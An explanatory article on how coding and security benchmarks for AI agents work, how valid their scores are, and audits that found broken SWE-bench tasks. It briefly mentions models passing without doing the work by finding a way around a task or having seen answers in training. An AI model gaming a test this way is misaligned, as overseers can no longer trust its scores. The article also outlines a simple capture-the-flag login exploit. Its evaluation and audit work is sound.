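# What Coding and Security Benchmark Scores Show about an AI System's Competence in Real Work

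## How coding and security benchmarks work

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts, so people can compare different AI systems on the same work. Coding benchmarks mostly involve fixing bugs in existing software or adding features to it. Security benchmarks mostly involve breaking into practice computer systems, though a few involve working out what happened in a past attack from its records. When AI developers release a model, they publish its scores on coding benchmarks and often on security benchmarks. Customers and policymakers rely on those scores to judge what the model can do.

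### Agents, harnesses and graders

These benchmarks usually test an agent, which is an AI model that works in a loop with tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. For *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built a typical agent for security tasks. At each step, the model reads its instructions and a record of its last few steps, then writes a response that contains one command. A program runs the command inside a container (a sealed-off software environment, here running Linux) and adds the output to the record. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps.

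A published score reflects both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and limits. Some papers call the harness a scaffold. SWE-agent, a common harness for coding tasks, has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks the code for errors and a search tool. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% on the same benchmark with a rival harness called Agentless. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites a much wider gap for the older GPT-4, which scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on one set of tasks, depending on the harness.

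A harness can limit how much money is spent on each attempt. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave each attempt at a security task a budget of $2.10 for running the model. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, solved 86.4% of the tasks on that budget. The same attempts would have solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80.

The grader is whatever determines whether an attempt passes. It may be a set of software tests, a hidden answer string, a rubric, an AI judge or a person. The pass rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks that the grader accepts, but conventions for calculating it vary. Kassianik and colleagues allow three submissions per task and average over three rounds. They also count a refusal as a failure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on their security tasks because it declined all 117 attempts before using any tools. They attribute this score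 to the model's safety filters and draw no conclusion from it about ability.

### One SWE-bench task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the model for much of the later work on coding benchmarks. Its tasks come from the public history of GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report faults or request features in "issues". Contributors respond with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code, and the project's maintainers merge the ones they approve. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that were merged, resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass.

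One of these tasks comes from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user called the function that lays out several charts side by side and passed 1 to the option that makes the charts share an axis. Python programmers often write 1 and 0 for "true" and "false", but the library rejected 1 as an invalid value and stopped with an error. The issue text contains the two lines of code that trigger the error, the error message, and one sentence on what the user expected.

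A model attempting the task gets that text and the repository (the project's whole collection of code) as it stood before the fix. It sees neither the human solution nor the tests that will decide the result. An average SWE-bench repository holds about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, so finding the code to change is a good part of the job. In this early experiment, Jimenez and colleagues did that part for the model. They gave Claude 2, then Anthropic's newest model, a single prompt containing the code that the human fix had changed, and took a single response. An agent today would search the repository itself, and could run the user's two lines to reproduce the error before changing any code.

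Claude 2 returned a patch, which is a file listing the lines to remove and the lines to add. The patch changed two conditions in one file. The old code translated the option into the library's internal setting only if the user wrote a literal "true" or "false"; the new code also did so for 1 and 0.

Then came the grading. The evaluation software applied the patch to the old repository and ran two groups of tests:

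- The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they show whether the patch solves the reported problem. This task has one.
- The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, and they catch a patch that breaks something else. This task has 39.

All 40 tests passed, and the task counted as resolved. The human contributor had solved the problem differently, by treating anything that was not text as a yes-or-no value, and had also removed an old warning in the same place. Jimenez and colleagues thought the human version was more concise and readable, but this did not affect the score.

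A patch earns credit only if it fixes the whole problem and breaks no existing tests. With the relevant files supplied in this way, Claude 2 produced 1,078 patches that the software could apply across the benchmark's 2,294 tasks. Of these patches, 110 resolved their task, a pass rate of 4.8% over all tasks. Another 26 fixed the reported problem but broke at least one existing test, and 15 fixed part of the problem and broke nothing. Those 41 patches earned no credit, and neither did the 471 that changed no test results.

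Most SWE-bench scores in AI developers' announcements came to refer to SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Before the release, 93 software developers screened the original tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Brand and Denain report that, by the screeners' estimates, an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the 500 tasks in under an hour.

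### Capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges

The standard security task is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player recovers a hidden string, the flag, from a practice system. People competed in these exercises long before AI agents did, and Zhang and colleagues took the 40 tasks in the Cybench benchmark from four human competitions.

Suppose the practice system is a website whose login page requires a password and a one-time code. The agent receives a short instruction to capture the flag, the server's address, and a copy of the site's source code with a dummy string in place of the flag. The real flag is on the running server, which the agent can reach only over the network. In the source code, the agent finds a username and password left in one file and a careless check of the one-time code in another. It writes a request that exploits both mistakes and sends it to the server.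 If the attack works, the server returns the flag and the agent submits it. The grader compares it with the stored answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Nobody has to judge the method, because there is hardly any way to get the flag without breaking in.

Competitions also provide a measure of a task's difficulty, which is the time the fastest human team took to solve it. In Cybench, these times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

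The exercises in a capture-the-flag suite are short and unrelated. Zhang and colleagues note that each one typically tests a single skill in a self-contained setting, whereas a real intrusion may chain several weaknesses together. A cyber range is a simulated network of computers built for rehearsing such a chain. The agent has to work from an entry point towards a distant target. It might have to map the network, find a password on one machine and use it to get into the next. Each step depends on the ones before, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. An evaluator can record how far along the chain the agent got, as well as whether it reached the target.

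### The benchmarks in use in October 2026

In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026), Berndt, Ralph and colleagues found nine coding benchmarks across the reports that accompanied three new models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three reports.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Grader |
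|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | Make large changes to open-source projects in five languages, from short descriptions | Hand-written tests of how the software behaves |
| FrontierCode | 150 | Write changes that a project's maintainers would merge | Tests, other automatic checks and an AI judge with a rubric |
| FrontierSWE | 34 | Build or speed up software; also scientific computing, visual reasoning and AI research | Automatic checks |
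| SWE-Atlas | 284 | Answer questions about a codebase, write tests, or restructure code | Automatic checks and an AI judge with a rubric |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | Resolve GitHub issues in nine programming languages | Software tests |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 | Resolve problems in JavaScript libraries where images or video form part of the task | Software tests |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | Resolve issues in 41 repositories, 18 of them proprietary | Software tests |
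| Terminal-Bench | 66 | Complete complex jobs by typing commands in a terminal | Automatic checks; each job is resolved or not |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 | Build a web application from a written specification | An AI agent that works through the finished application in a browser |

The SWE-bench descendants build their tasks the same way as the matplotlib task. DeepSWE differs because people wrote its tasks and tests from scratch, so no finished solution exists in a project's public history. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026) describes each task in the download as a folder containing the instructions that the agent reads, a recipe for rebuilding the container, a settings file and the tests.

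In three of the nine benchmarks, an AI system does part of the grading because the makers wanted to score qualities that tests often miss. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the rubric gives weighted credit, but a submission that fails any criterion marked as a blocker gets zero. Vibe Code Bench is more lenient about small defects. A workflow in the finished application, such as a user signing up, passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed, and the score is the average share of workflows that pass.

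Security benchmarks vary more. Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles graded by matching flags, is still a common reference point. CVE-Bench uses flaws in real web applications instead of puzzles. In BountyBench, which also uses real codebases, the agent must detect, exploit or patch vulnerabilities for which companies had offered dollar rewards. BOTS v1, which the software company Splunk first made as a contest for human analysts, tests defense. The agent searches a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about a website defacement and a ransomware infection. The grader awards points for correct answers and deducts points for any hints used.

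### Why code and security get so much of the testing

One reason coding and security tasks suit benchmarks is that a machine can check the results. A benchmark builder needs tasks that are hard to do but easy to verify, and most professional work is hard to verify. An expert needs some hours to judge whether a legal brief is good or a reorganisation sensible, and two experts may well disagree. Software tests run quickly and give the same result each time, and in security tasks a program can check whether the submitted flag, a secret string, matches the correct one. Jimenez and colleagues cite ease of verification as the attraction of coding tasks.

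The work is also easier to test because it happens entirely on a computer. A tester can copy the agent's working environment into a container, reset it after each attempt and run hundreds of attempts in parallel, without needing clients or a laboratory. Both fields had also already accumulated suitable problems with known solutions for their own purposes, in GitHub's archives and past security competitions.

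Some of these tests exist to assess risk. OpenAI adopted SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking dangerous abilities. Under that framework, finishing software projects without supervision counted towards a model's risk level for autonomy. Security skill is a more direct worry, because an agent that finds and exploits weaknesses unaided is as useful to a criminal as to a company that wants to find its own weaknesses first. Zhang and colleagues mention both uses and point to a 2023 US executive order that called for more effort on benchmarks of cybersecurity risk.

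### How fast benchmarks run out

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Coding and security benchmarks now become saturated within a few years, sometimes sooner.

When SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when an automatic search selected the relevant files. By August 2024, the leading agents had reached 20% on the same tasks, according to OpenAI, and GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the newly screened Verified set. In 2026, the article *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* described models as achieving nearly 100% on SWE-bench and its variants, but cautioned that the problems may have entered training data.

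Cybench scores have also risen. In 2024, no model that Zhang and colleagues tested could solve a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, unless it was given step-by-step guidance. About two years later, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of a 39-task version in tests by Kassianik and colleagues, at an average cost of $1.16 per solved task. The harness had changed as well as the model, so the model doesn't account for all of the rise.

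Some replacement benchmarks start with higher scores than SWE-bench did. Datacurve released DeepSWE in May 2026 as a harder alternative to the SWE-bench family, but the first leader that *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports, again GPT-5.5, solved 70% of it. Other new tests start with very low scores. ProgramBench requires an agent to recreate a whole program from its documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read. In the same article, the best model succeeded on 3% of the 200 programs, even when passing 95% of the tests counted as success. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports much room for improvement in test writing and refactoring, but also that models are quickly saturating simple issue-fixing when it is graded only by tests. A low score in a new benchmark's first month is weak evidence of a lasting limit, since the best score on SWE-bench was also low at first, at 1.96%, and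 later rose sharply.

Raykar's *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?* explains that a 25% score on SWE-bench Pro means that a quarter of the agent's solutions to a set of well-defined issues with specific requirements passed the tests. A score of 94% or 99% has the same narrow meaning, with a higher pass rate. People who consult these scores generally want to know whether the agent would do as well in a company's private code or against a defended network, and whether its success tells them anything about work outside programming and security.

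## Stating the claim that a score is meant to support

Suppose a software company wants an agent to take over routine maintenance of its billing system. One candidate scores 80% on a benchmark of open-source bug reports, and a manager concludes that it can do the job. The score describes what happened on the benchmark's tasks. The conclusion concerns code that the agent has never seen, so the manager needs some further premises to reach it:

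1. The grader's verdicts are right. The solutions it accepted work, and the ones it rejected don't.
2. The tasks represent the ability that the manager has in mind, which here is software maintenance.
3. Success under test conditions predicts success in real work in the same field. This is near transfer.
4. Success in that field predicts success in other fields. This is far transfer.

The 80% score supports trusting the agent with the billing system only if the benchmark's verdicts are correct, its tasks are representative, and the agent's performance carries over to similar work (near transfer). If any of these conditions fails, the agent may still be good at billing code, but the score is no longer a reason to think so. Far transfer, to very different work, matters only if the manager also wants to use the same score to justify giving the agent work on next year's budget.

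### How each premise can fail

A grader can accept a wrong solution (a false pass), typically because the tests never exercise the case that the solution gets wrong. It can also reject a right solution (a false fail), for instance because a test requires an exact error message that the task description never gave. False passes push a score above the agent's true success rate, and false fails push it below. Even a capture-the-flag grader, which only compares strings, can give a misleading result. If the builder of the exercise left the flag in a file that anyone could read, a matching flag doesn't show that the agent broke in.

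Tasks misrepresent an ability when they leave out part of it. Maintenance, for example, includes noticing that a reported bug no longer exists. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) tested this by applying the human fix to tasks from SWE-bench Verified before giving the agent the original bug report. The right response was to change nothing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of their runs. Newer models may do better, but a benchmark can't detect this error if every task contains a real bug.

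Near transfer can fail even with a perfect grader and well-chosen tasks, because a test changes the conditions of the work. The agent in a test gets a ready-made environment, a written description of the problem and a clean start on every task. On the billing system, it may get only a one-line complaint from a customer and no access to the live database, and it may not be able to start over after charging 4,000 people twice. An agent attacking a real network may face defenders who notice it and lock it out. Real work can also be easier than the test, because an agent can ask a colleague what the complaint meant, and a company may allow it far more time and money than a tester would.

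Preparation for a test can also break the link between the score and the claim it is meant to support. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses coaching for mental tests. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, the test is still a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. The same reasoning applies when a developer trains a model on thousands of benchmark-style tasks. The training alone doesn't discredit the score, since the model's ordinary coding may have improved just as much.

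Far transfer fails if success depends on something specific to the field. A coding agent can run the tests, read the error and try again, but few legal or managerial tasks offer similar feedback. Cronbach and Meehl describe a comparable problem with a questionnaire that compared students' interests with those of men happy in various occupations. Most of the students with high engineering scores were in engineering careers 19 years later. This was good evidence for the engineering score but only slight evidence for the scores in art, management or social work, because interest in engineering may stabilize earlier in life than the others. Cronbach and Meehl would have trusted an untested score if thirty others had all predicted careers correctly. By that standard, successes in many different kinds of work would support a claim of general competence much better than many successes in coding.

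### Where the idea of validity comes from

Psychologists worked on the manager's problem long before AI benchmarks existed. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before anyone published a psychological test. Cronbach and Meehl sat on that committee, and their paper explains the committee's main new idea, construct validity. A construct is an attribute that testers assume people have and expect test performance to reflect, such as anxiety or skill at software engineering, and that nobody can observe directly.

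They give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations matter too. The test might measure academic ambition, with ambitious students sweating when they fail. The tester now needs more evidence, such as whether the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and whether they are unrelated to career aims.

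Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." This also applies to pass rates. The claim that an agent resolved 80% of a benchmark's tasks needs little support beyond a sound grader. Concluding that the agent has strong software engineering skills requires more evidence, because that is a claim about a construct.

They also warn that a failed prediction doesn't by itself show what caused the failure. If the agent with the 80% score maintains the billing system badly, there could be several explanations, each calling for a different remedy. The benchmark may be a bad measure of bug fixing. It may measure bug fixing well, and the mistake was to assume that maintenance requires the same skill. Or the company may have run a poor trial, for example by giving the agent no way to build the software.

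Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later argued that these questions belong together. For Messick (1987), in *Validity*, there is only one type of validity, construct validity, and it takes several lines of evidence to support it. Two terms from this tradition are useful for finding faults in a benchmark:

- Construct underrepresentation means that the test covers too little of the ability. A coding benchmark made up entirely of bug fixes underrepresents software engineering, since it includes no design work and no review of other people's code.
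- Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the ability moves the scores. Claude Fable 5's 0% on security tasks, which came entirely from refusals, is an extreme case.

A benchmark can have both problems at once, to different degrees. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, calls validity "a matter of degree, not all or none", and new findings can raise or lower it.

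Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, treated validation as an argument in which the tester writes out the steps from a performance to a conclusion and checks whether each one is plausible. The four premises above form such an argument. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises Kane's position as the view that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score. The same 80% may be good enough for shortlisting agents but useless for deciding whether one of them can work unsupervised.

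Wang and colleagues tested one such use, choosing a safe model for an agent by a single safety score. They compared 18 models on three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, where a high score means the model completes little of the harmful work requested of it. On R-Judge, where a model judges whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe, it came last at recognising harmless records, getting 4% of them right. Wang and colleagues object to using one of the scores as "the" safety score, but they don't call either benchmark invalid, since the two measure different behaviour.

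### Four kinds of evidence

Content validity concerns how well a test covers the relevant work. Cronbach and Meehl describe establishing it by defining the universe of relevant items and sampling from it systematically. For the billing system, the company could list everything its maintenance team did last year, from bug fixes and library upgrades to emergency repairs, and check how much of that list the benchmark includes. SWE-bench did not start from such a list, and its selection rules excluded every problem that developers fixed without changing the tests.

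A score has predictive validity if it forecasts later results. An evaluator could score ten agents on capture-the-flag exercises, then run them in authorised tests of real company networks and count the serious weaknesses each finds. A strong correlation would support using the exercises to forecast real results, even if the exercises look nothing like real networks. Cronbach and Meehl note that an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something the employer does care about. The outcome measure needs scrutiny too, because counting every weakness would reward an agent for reporting trivial ones.

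Convergent validity means that different measures of the same ability agree. Two coding benchmarks with different graders should rank the same models in roughly the same order. Mehta found a clear failure of convergent validity between how often coding agents submitted a patch and how often the patch passed the tests. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run and Gemini in 70% of runs, but Gemini resolved the task in 50% of runs and GPT-5 in only 44%. A company that tracked only submission rates would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

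Showing whether two benchmarks agree requires testing a good number of models. In early runs with seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, with a rank correlation of −0.64. (A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.) With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

A measure has discriminant validity if it correlates more strongly with tests of the same ability than with tests of other abilities. If capture-the-flag scores correlated as strongly with scores on a general-knowledge exam as with scores on other hacking tests, they would be poor evidence of hacking skill in particular. They might only show which models are better overall.

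Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both kinds of evidence in 56 benchmarks, using 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as well as they agreed with each other, which made the two concepts hard to tell apart.

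The method of scoring also mattered, sometimes more than the concept. For a subset of the benchmarks, Desai and colleagues estimated the effects of a shared label and a shared answer format together, and the format had about twice the weight (0.275 against 0.138). Some benchmarks resembled another group more than their own. BBQ, a popular test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did, at least on its accuracy score.

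These results have more than one possible explanation. Desai and colleagues point out that a single dimension of general model ability may drive performance on many benchmarks, and their analysis doesn't remove its effect. They also used only tasks that a model answers in one turn, so the findings don't apply directly to coding agents. The findings still give a reason to doubt that a label such as "software engineering capability" identifies a separate ability just because a benchmark's makers chose it.

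### What reviewers have found in AI benchmarks

The boldest claims about benchmarks have concerned general ability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised researchers for treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones towards flexible, general AI. Their main cases were ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The title alludes to a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street puppet, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world and finds a door marked "everything else", which leads outside.

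Raji and colleagues argue that a "general" benchmark can't represent vision or language as a whole, because its contents are a finite selection, often made from whatever material was easy to get. They recommend benchmarks with narrower, clearly stated purposes, along with other ways of examining a system, such as audits and error analysis. Theirs is a position paper, so it doesn't measure how badly ImageNet or GLUE scores mislead, but its argument also applies to treating a coding score as a measure of general competence.

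In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how benchmark makers support their claims. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search, an automatic screen by GPT-4o mini and a manual check reduced these to 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about each paper.

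Nearly every paper had a weakness, and the weaknesses match the premises of the manager's argument quite well. Some concern what the tasks represent. Although 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to test, almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Benchmarks often used tasks that were convenient, with 12.3% taking tasks only from readily available material and another 27.0% doing so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

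There was less evidence on near transfer. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of them readers could not tell whether one model's small lead was due to chance. About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure.

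The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and several of the coding benchmarks now in use first appeared in blog posts. Only 5.7% of the sample covered code generation. One expert assessed most of the papers, and when two experts assessed the same paper, their agreement was moderate. The percentages are best read as describing common practice in academic research up to 2024.

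Bean and colleagues also show that whether a benchmark is valid depends on the claim its scores are meant to support. They examined GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and found it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths. They were less comfortable with treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

Berndt and colleagues asked similar questions about the nine coding benchmarks they found in recent model reports. With help from a language model, one of them read the publications that introduced the benchmarks and noted what each benchmark was supposed to measure and how it produced a score. They set FrontierSWE aside because its launch post gave too little information. Of the other eight, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual came with an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure. For the other six, the researchers had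 to infer the ability from the tasks.

Seven of the eight benchmarks report the share of tasks passed, and most of them report nothing else. Berndt and colleagues argue that this share may be good evidence that an agent can implement a change, but doesn't establish whether the agent can understand requirements, design a system, review code or maintain software over time. Benchmark makers also record different background details about their tasks, which makes it hard to compare results on similar tasks. Of the seven benchmarks with enough public data, four list each task's programming language and only two give any measure of its difficulty.

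The researchers write that their findings identify possible threats to validity "without establishing that any benchmark is invalid". They did not check how each benchmark's makers had validated it, so evidence missing from their notes may still exist. The study is preliminary, and the labels for six benchmarks rest on the researchers' own interpretation.

Russo draws a harsher conclusion in *A Bad Benchmark Does More Damage Than No Benchmark at All*, arguing that a company with no data knows it is uncertain, while a company with a flawed score believes it has settled the matter and stops looking. This is a fair warning about how people buy software, but it is less convincing as a case against having the score. A company can use a flawed score to rule out the weakest candidates and then test the others on its own code, and Russo himself recommends a trial of that kind.

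### Able, dependable and useful

Even a good argument from test scores to workplace performance can reach the wrong conclusion if "can do the job" is vague. A security agency worried about criminals may want to know whether an agent can ever break into a certain kind of system, since an attacker can run it a hundred times and needs only one success. A company that installs an agent's patches without reading them needs the agent to be right almost every time. An employer deciding whether to pay for the agent needs to know whether its work is worth the price.

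In Mehta's experiment, each model attempted the same 50 tasks five times, and its score depended on how success was counted. GPT-5 succeeded in 44% of its runs but solved 31 of the 50 tasks (62%) at least once. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in 65% of its runs but solved only 27 tasks (54%) on all five attempts. A headline pass rate based on one attempt per task can't distinguish tasks a model solves every time from those it solves only sometimes.

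An agent can also be consistently wrong. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time on the 19 tasks it never solved. Its patches for a given task resembled each other far more than patches for different tasks did, which suggests that it kept misreading the problem in the same way. Taking the majority answer from five runs would not have helped on those tasks.

An agent's usefulness depends on facts outside the benchmark. An agent that is right 95% of the time may save no time if a developer has to spend as long checking each patch as writing it, while one that is right 30% of the time may be well worth using if it looks for security holes overnight and a quick test confirms each real one in the morning. The employer also has to consider how much harm a mistake would do and what the staff would otherwise have done with the time.

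### The argument in numbers

With a few invented numbers, the manager can see how much each premise matters. Suppose that an agent passes 90% of a benchmark's tasks, and that a careful review finds 75% of those passes sound. Its true success rate on the benchmark is then 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%. Suppose also that 60% of the company's real tasks resemble the tested ones, and that the agent succeeds on 20% of the rest. Its expected success rate across the company's work is:

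0.6 × 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.405 + 0.08 = 48.5%

An agent with a 90% score would fail at slightly more than half of the job. This calculation assumes that every failed attempt is a real failure, which is too harsh if the grader sometimes rejects correct solutions. It also assumes that, on familiar kinds of task, the agent does as well in the company as it did in the test. The table changes one number or assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed.

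| Change to the example | Expected success in the company's work |
|---|---|
| No change | 48.5% |
| The agent passes 100% of the benchmark instead of 90% | 53.0% |
| All of the passes are sound instead of 75% | 62.0% |
| 90% of the company's tasks resemble the tested ones instead of 60% | 62.8% |
| The agent succeeds on 50% of the unfamiliar tasks instead of 20% | 60.5% |
| Half of the failed attempts were right solutions that the grader rejected | 51.5% |
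| Working conditions cost the agent a fifth of its successes on familiar tasks | 40.4% |

A perfect score on the benchmark would raise the 48.5% estimate by only 4.5 points. The manager would learn more by checking how many of the passes are sound and how much of the company's work resembles the benchmark, because a wrong guess about either could shift the estimate by more than ten points. The estimate applies to software work at one company, and none of these figures covers far transfer, so the manager would need separate evidence about how the system handles budgets before putting it in charge of one.

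## Checking that the score is accurate

The first premise of the manager's argument was that the grader's verdicts are right. An evaluator can test that premise in stages, starting with the tasks, because a fault in a task affects every model that attempts it. The next stage is to check whether a model passed without doing the work, either because it saw the answer during training or because it found a way around the task during the test. The last stage is to check the harness, because it can change a score even when every verdict is right.

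### Submitting the known answer

An evaluator can submit a task's reference solution, usually the change that the project's maintainers merged, as if an agent had written it. The reference solution should pass every time. If it fails, the problem is in the benchmark or the computers running it, and some of the models' failures probably have the same cause.

The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) reports this check on FeatBench, a set of 156 tasks in which an agent adds a feature to an existing Python project. Over five runs, 37.31% of the reference solutions passed on average. About a third of the tasks came from one project, Conan, and their reference solutions failed in every run, apparently because of a misconfigured build tool.

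GPT-5 scored 21.8% on this version of FeatBench, but the reference solutions, which are the correct answers, scored only 37.31%. The team then repaired the software that the tasks depended on. This raised the reference solutions to 83.33% and nearly doubled GPT-5's score, to 41.03%, without any change to the model. Next, the team ran the tests with a different program, which gave each task enough memory and kept clashing tests apart, and the reference solutions rose to 95.19%. Finally, the team dropped one task and a few unreliable tests, and the reference solutions for the remaining 155 tasks passed 99.81% of the time over ten runs.

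Errors of this kind lower scores, and they can affect one tester but not another. When the same team checked SWE-bench Verified, 454 of the 500 reference solutions passed at first. After the team downloaded fresh copies of the official containers, 481 passed, and in ten runs outside the company's network an average of 492.8 passed. The network's proxy settings had broken several projects' tests. The team's first harness also copied the code into a second folder, so the agent edited one copy while the grader tested the other.

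As a second check, the team recommends running an "agent" that does nothing and submits an empty patch. It should score 0%, and any task it passes gives credit for no work. Neither check needs a model, so both take little compute. But both miss an important fault, a test that accepts only the reference solution. In most SWE-bench tasks, the tests came from the same pull request as that solution, so a test this narrow would appear to work perfectly.

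### Tests that reject right solutions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable model or person. All of these tasks had passed the 2024 screening, in which three experts read each one.

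In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail of the human solution that was missing from the task description. For example, one task is to make pylint, a code-checking tool, include Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human contributor created. An agent that solves the problem using a function with a different name fails, because the tests crash when the import fails, before they check anything.

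In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't ask for. For example, one pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems in the same function. The benchmark's description covers only one of these problems, but its tests cover all three, so models often failed despite making the fix they were asked for. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model, o3, had trouble with, and tests that reject right solutions are likely to be concentrated among them. The 82 faulty tasks it found mean that at least 16.4% of the full 500 are faulty. The audit was also unlikely to include tasks whose tests are too weak to catch a wrong solution, because o3 would probably have passed those consistently.

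### Tests that accept wrong solutions

To find weak tests, an evaluator has to examine solutions that passed. A study by You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu, cited in *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), examined patches that SWE-bench counted as resolving their tasks. Of these, 7.8% failed other tests that the projects' developers had written, and 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix. The 7.8% figure is better evidence of false passes, because a patch can behave differently from the human fix and still be correct.

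*Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) examined EDIT-Bench, whose 108 core problems ask a model to edit code according to a short instruction. There were 15 problems that none of 40 models had solved. In 11 of them, the cause was a fault in the benchmark, such as a test that no solution could pass, rather than a limit in the models' ability.

Yet other EDIT-Bench problems were not tested thoroughly. The median problem had four tests, and 14 problems had only one. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined 39 problems whose tests ran less than three quarters of the edited code. For 59% of them, the tests would not have detected a model changing code it had no reason to touch.

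Stronger tests can also change how models rank. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur cite work by Liu and colleagues on HumanEval, an older benchmark of short programming problems. Adding tests to HumanEval cut the scores of several leading models by 19.3% to 28.9% and reversed some of their rankings.

### Three audits of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI advised other developers to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in July, after auditing SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task in its working environment and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4%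 of the set). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- Overly strict tests reject working solutions because of details that the prompt never specified.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer.
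- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers judged these to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents and researchers. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not select, so the audit would have missed any faults in them.

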